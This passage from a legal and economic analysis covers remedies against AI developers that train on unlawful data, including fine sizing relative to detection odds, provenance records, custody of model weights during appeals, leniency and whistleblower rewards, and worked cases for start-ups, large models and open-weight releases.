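| 10% | $720 million | $750 million | $62 million |

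Mistakes about the chance of detection matter most when that chance is low. To deter equally well, the fine has to rise by about $3 million if the chance falls from 50% to 49%, but by about $87 million if it falls from 10% to 9%. An enforcer would therefore do better to catch more firms than to refine its estimate of the penalty. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% has the same effect as adding $156 million to the fine.

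Few laws allow a fine this large against a firm that earns $120 million a year. The FTC usually can't fine a first offender at all. The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the cap for this firm is €20 million. Statutory damages under US copyright law could reach $96 million, either at the ordinary minimum of $750 each for 128,000 registered books or at the maximum of $150,000 each for 640 that the firm copied wilfully.

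A private claimant who asks for both money and a ban may also face the rule against double recovery. In 2025 a federal judge cut a $452 million verdict for Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, to $59 million. According to Faegre Drinker's *Future Damages and Future Injunction May Constitute Double Recovery*, the jury had awarded damages for future use of Insulet's trade secrets, and a permanent injunction already prohibited that use. A copyright owner who asked for a model's future profits as well as its deletion would face the same objection. The objection is weaker against the $96 million fine, which offsets the chance that the firm would have escaped.

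### Records and the burden of proof

Requiring developers to prove where their data came from may be the cheapest way to raise the chance of detection. Mukherjee and Chang describe a "Provenance Packet" that a developer would produce when its model came under suspicion. It would contain digital fingerprints of each training dataset, the licences, a chart of which checkpoint descended from which, and the scripts needed to repeat the build. Only the other side's outside lawyers and experts could see it. If the documents did not settle the dispute, the court could appoint a neutral expert to test the model under seal and report the conclusions without revealing the weights.

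Their presumption applies only to descendants of a model that a court has condemned. A general duty would require every commercial developer to keep these records from the start of training. If the records were missing, a court would presume that the developer had used the disputed data. In the worked example, poor records halved the enforcer's chance of proving the offence to 25%, and a presumption could restore it to 50% or more.

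There would also need to be a separate penalty for missing records, or a firm would lose nothing by destroying incriminating ones. A firm that keeps its records could still leave datasets off its list, because fingerprints can show that the list hasn't been altered but not that it was complete.

Record-keeping costs are a heavier burden for small developers. Mukherjee and Chang expect standard tools and certified clean datasets to reduce these costs and argue that legal uncertainty already hurts small firms more. Exempting small firms would be risky, since a start-up with one model has the most to gain from keeping no records.

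Some of this already exists in law. The EU AI Act requires a public summary of training content. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Neither law requires a list of individual works. The TRAIN Act, which US senators reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner with a good-faith suspicion subpoena a developer's training records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume that an AI provider had used a cultural work if there was some indication that this was likely. Neither bill appears to have become law.

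### Holding the weights during an appeal

An appeal can last longer than a model's commercial life. If the developer appeals in month 18 and keeps selling the model for six more months, deletion costs it nothing. If it has to delete the model immediately and then wins the appeal, nobody can restore the model. Appeals courts do reverse large judgments. In May 2026, a divided Federal Circuit panel threw out Insulet's award because the company had sued too late (Pankow, 2026, *Divided Federal Circuit Panel Nixes $452 Million Trade Secret Judgment as Time-Barred*).

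A neutral custodian could hold the weights until the appeal ends. The firm would stop using the model, give the custodian an encrypted copy, and destroy all other copies. Neither the firm nor the custodian could decrypt it alone. The custodian would also keep the record of training order that lineage tests need. US copyright law already comes close to allowing this, since section 503(a) lets a court impound infringing copies and the articles used to make them while a case is pending. The FTC's Everalbum order, by contrast, let the company itself store models as evidence.

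Custody doesn't reveal hidden copies, and a firm that wins its appeal will have lost months of sales. Courts can require a private claimant to post security against that loss before granting a preliminary ban. That requirement discourages opportunists, but few authors could post $60 million in security.

### Whom the order binds, and who signs

The order in the diamond case is a good template. It covered two Iljin companies, a named individual, their employees, agents and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It also covered equipment "substantially derived, directly or indirectly" from the stolen documents. Iljin had 30 days to destroy or return everything and to swear that it had done so. If it broke the production ban, the ban's seven-year term would pause until it complied.

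GE could appoint and pay an independent auditor to inspect Iljin's premises and books. The auditor would report only if Iljin was breaking the order, which kept Iljin's other business information private. By contrast, Facebook itself hired the firm that assessed its privacy programme.

An order against an AI developer should also ban distillation starting on the day of notice, and cover companies under the same ownership and anyone who receives the weights after learning of the investigation. It would still not cover a buyer who got a copy earlier without knowing of the investigation.

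A deletion order could make a chief executive's sworn statement more reliable by also requiring every engineer who had access to the weights to certify that they have deleted their own copies. Investigators would then know whom to question, and a refusal to certify would be a warning. Many companies already use a similar system for their accounts. American law requires chief executives to certify the accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones, so they make lower managers sign for their own figures.

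### Rewarding firms and employees who come forward

Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a firm that confesses should be charged slightly less than its expected sanction. For the developer in the worked example, the expected sanction is $78 million, so in month 18 the enforcer could delete the model and charge just under $18 million. But a developer that privately puts its chance of getting caught at 25% won't confess unless the total is below $39 million, and at that level the offence is still profitable.

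This idea has been tested best on price-fixing cartels. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins. Confessions rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The economist Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), found that the number of cartels discovered jumped after the change and then fell below its earlier level. This is what one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

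Cartel members confess largely because they fear that another member will do so first. An AI developer that downloads a pirated library usually has no partner who might confess, so leniency alone would probably work less well. An enforcer could create similar pressure by offering leniency to the first company in the supply chain to report, whether the developer, the dataset supplier or a customer that received the weights.

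Private lawsuits also discourage developers from confessing. A developer that admitted copying 500,000 registered books would give the copyright owners evidence for at least $375 million in ordinary statutory damages, even if the official fine were small. Congress addressed this problem for cartels in 2004 by limiting the damages a confessing member owes its victims if it cooperates with them. Developers would need similar protection, which would reduce what authors could recover.

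Rewards for employees who report violations would give the firm more reason to fear detection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. On a $96 million fine, that would be $9.6 million to $28.8 million. If such rewards raised the chance of detection from 50% to 75%, the fine could fall to $44 million. The FTC has no comparable programme, and it would have no money to share with whistleblowers if a first offence carried no fine.

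Current AI whistleblower law protects employees who report violations but does not pay them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Unlawful training data alone would rarely pose such a risk. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would protect employees who report a wider range of violations. A reward programme would have to refuse payment to anyone who caused the violation. Otherwise, an employee could slip a pirated file into the training data and report it to collect the reward.

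### A start-up whose model rests on unlawful data

Suppose a face recognition start-up built its only product on photos it had no right to use, with the same earnings and gain as in the worked example. Deletion passes the proportionality test here because the photos supplied most of the model's value. In month 18 the start-up has $60 million in cash. Deletion and a fine that takes all the cash would cost it $120 million in total. With even odds of facing both, it expects to lose $60 million, which is $18 million less than it gained. A larger fine wouldn't increase the expected loss, because the start-up has no more cash to take.

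Raising the chance of detection to 65% would close the gap, so the record-keeping duty and the whistleblower reward are the most useful additions. The order should also cover successor models, put the weights into custody immediately, and personally ban the founders from selling face recognition for a period equal to the time the photos saved them. Otherwise they could close the company and build the product again under another name.

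This design still fails if the order comes after the company has paid out its money and closed. It can't reach a buyer abroad who already has the weights, and once the ban ends, the engineers may use what they remember.

### A large model with a small unlawful share

Suppose a developer knowingly included 48 billion tokens of pirated books in the 13 trillion used to train a general-purpose model worth $1 billion. If all tokens contributed equally, the books would account for $3.7 million of the model's value. If they were worth ten times the average, they would account for $37 million. Mukherjee and Chang note that copyright law requires the infringer to prove which of its profits did not come from the infringement, so a court could use the higher figure unless the developer's records disproved it. With a 25% chance of detection, deterrence would require a payment of four times that, or $148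 million.

Deletion would take far more and would disrupt customers who had nothing to do with the books. Instead, the court could require the developer to train its next model without the books or text generated by the tainted model, and have an auditor check the training run. It could also delay that model's release by the amount of time the piracy saved. Existing customers would keep their service, while the developer would fall behind its competitors. No court appears to have ordered such a delay for an AI model, but the judge in the diamond case did consider Iljin's wilful wrongdoing when he set the length of its ban.

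Only a public enforcer or a single class of owners should be able to ask for deletion, to prevent hold-up, and a court should order it mainly if the developer breaks the other terms. A rich developer may still treat $148 million as the price of a library. Authors who would have refused to license their books lose that choice, and the developer keeps earning money from the old model until it is replaced. The estimate of the books' value could also be badly wrong.

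### An open-weight model

Deleting a developer's own copy of a model does little once the developer has published the weights. In Wilf-Townsend's example, other people hold millions of copies of Meta's LLaMA, and tens of thousands of developers have built software on it. He thinks this could count against deletion, since deletion would not end the harm, or in favour of it, since the developer made the harm worse by publishing. He suspects that individual lawsuits may not be able to solve the problem.

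Making the developer pay over its gains is a weak remedy here too, since it may have earned little direct income. Statutory damages work better because they depend on the number of works copied. A court could also ban the developer from hosting, updating or selling support for the model. If the weights contain a copy of a book, its author can ask websites to take the weights down, but would have to repeat the request wherever the files reappeared.

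Published weights make detection easier, because anyone can run tests that require the model's probabilities. The most useful control is a provenance check before release, while it can still stop publication. Utsunomiya and colleagues favour such checks for all developers. The EU AI Act exempts many open models from some of its documentation duties but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. A careless research group might delay publication if it had to produce provenance records first, but a developer with no income and no presence in the country could still publish the weights and ignore any later order.
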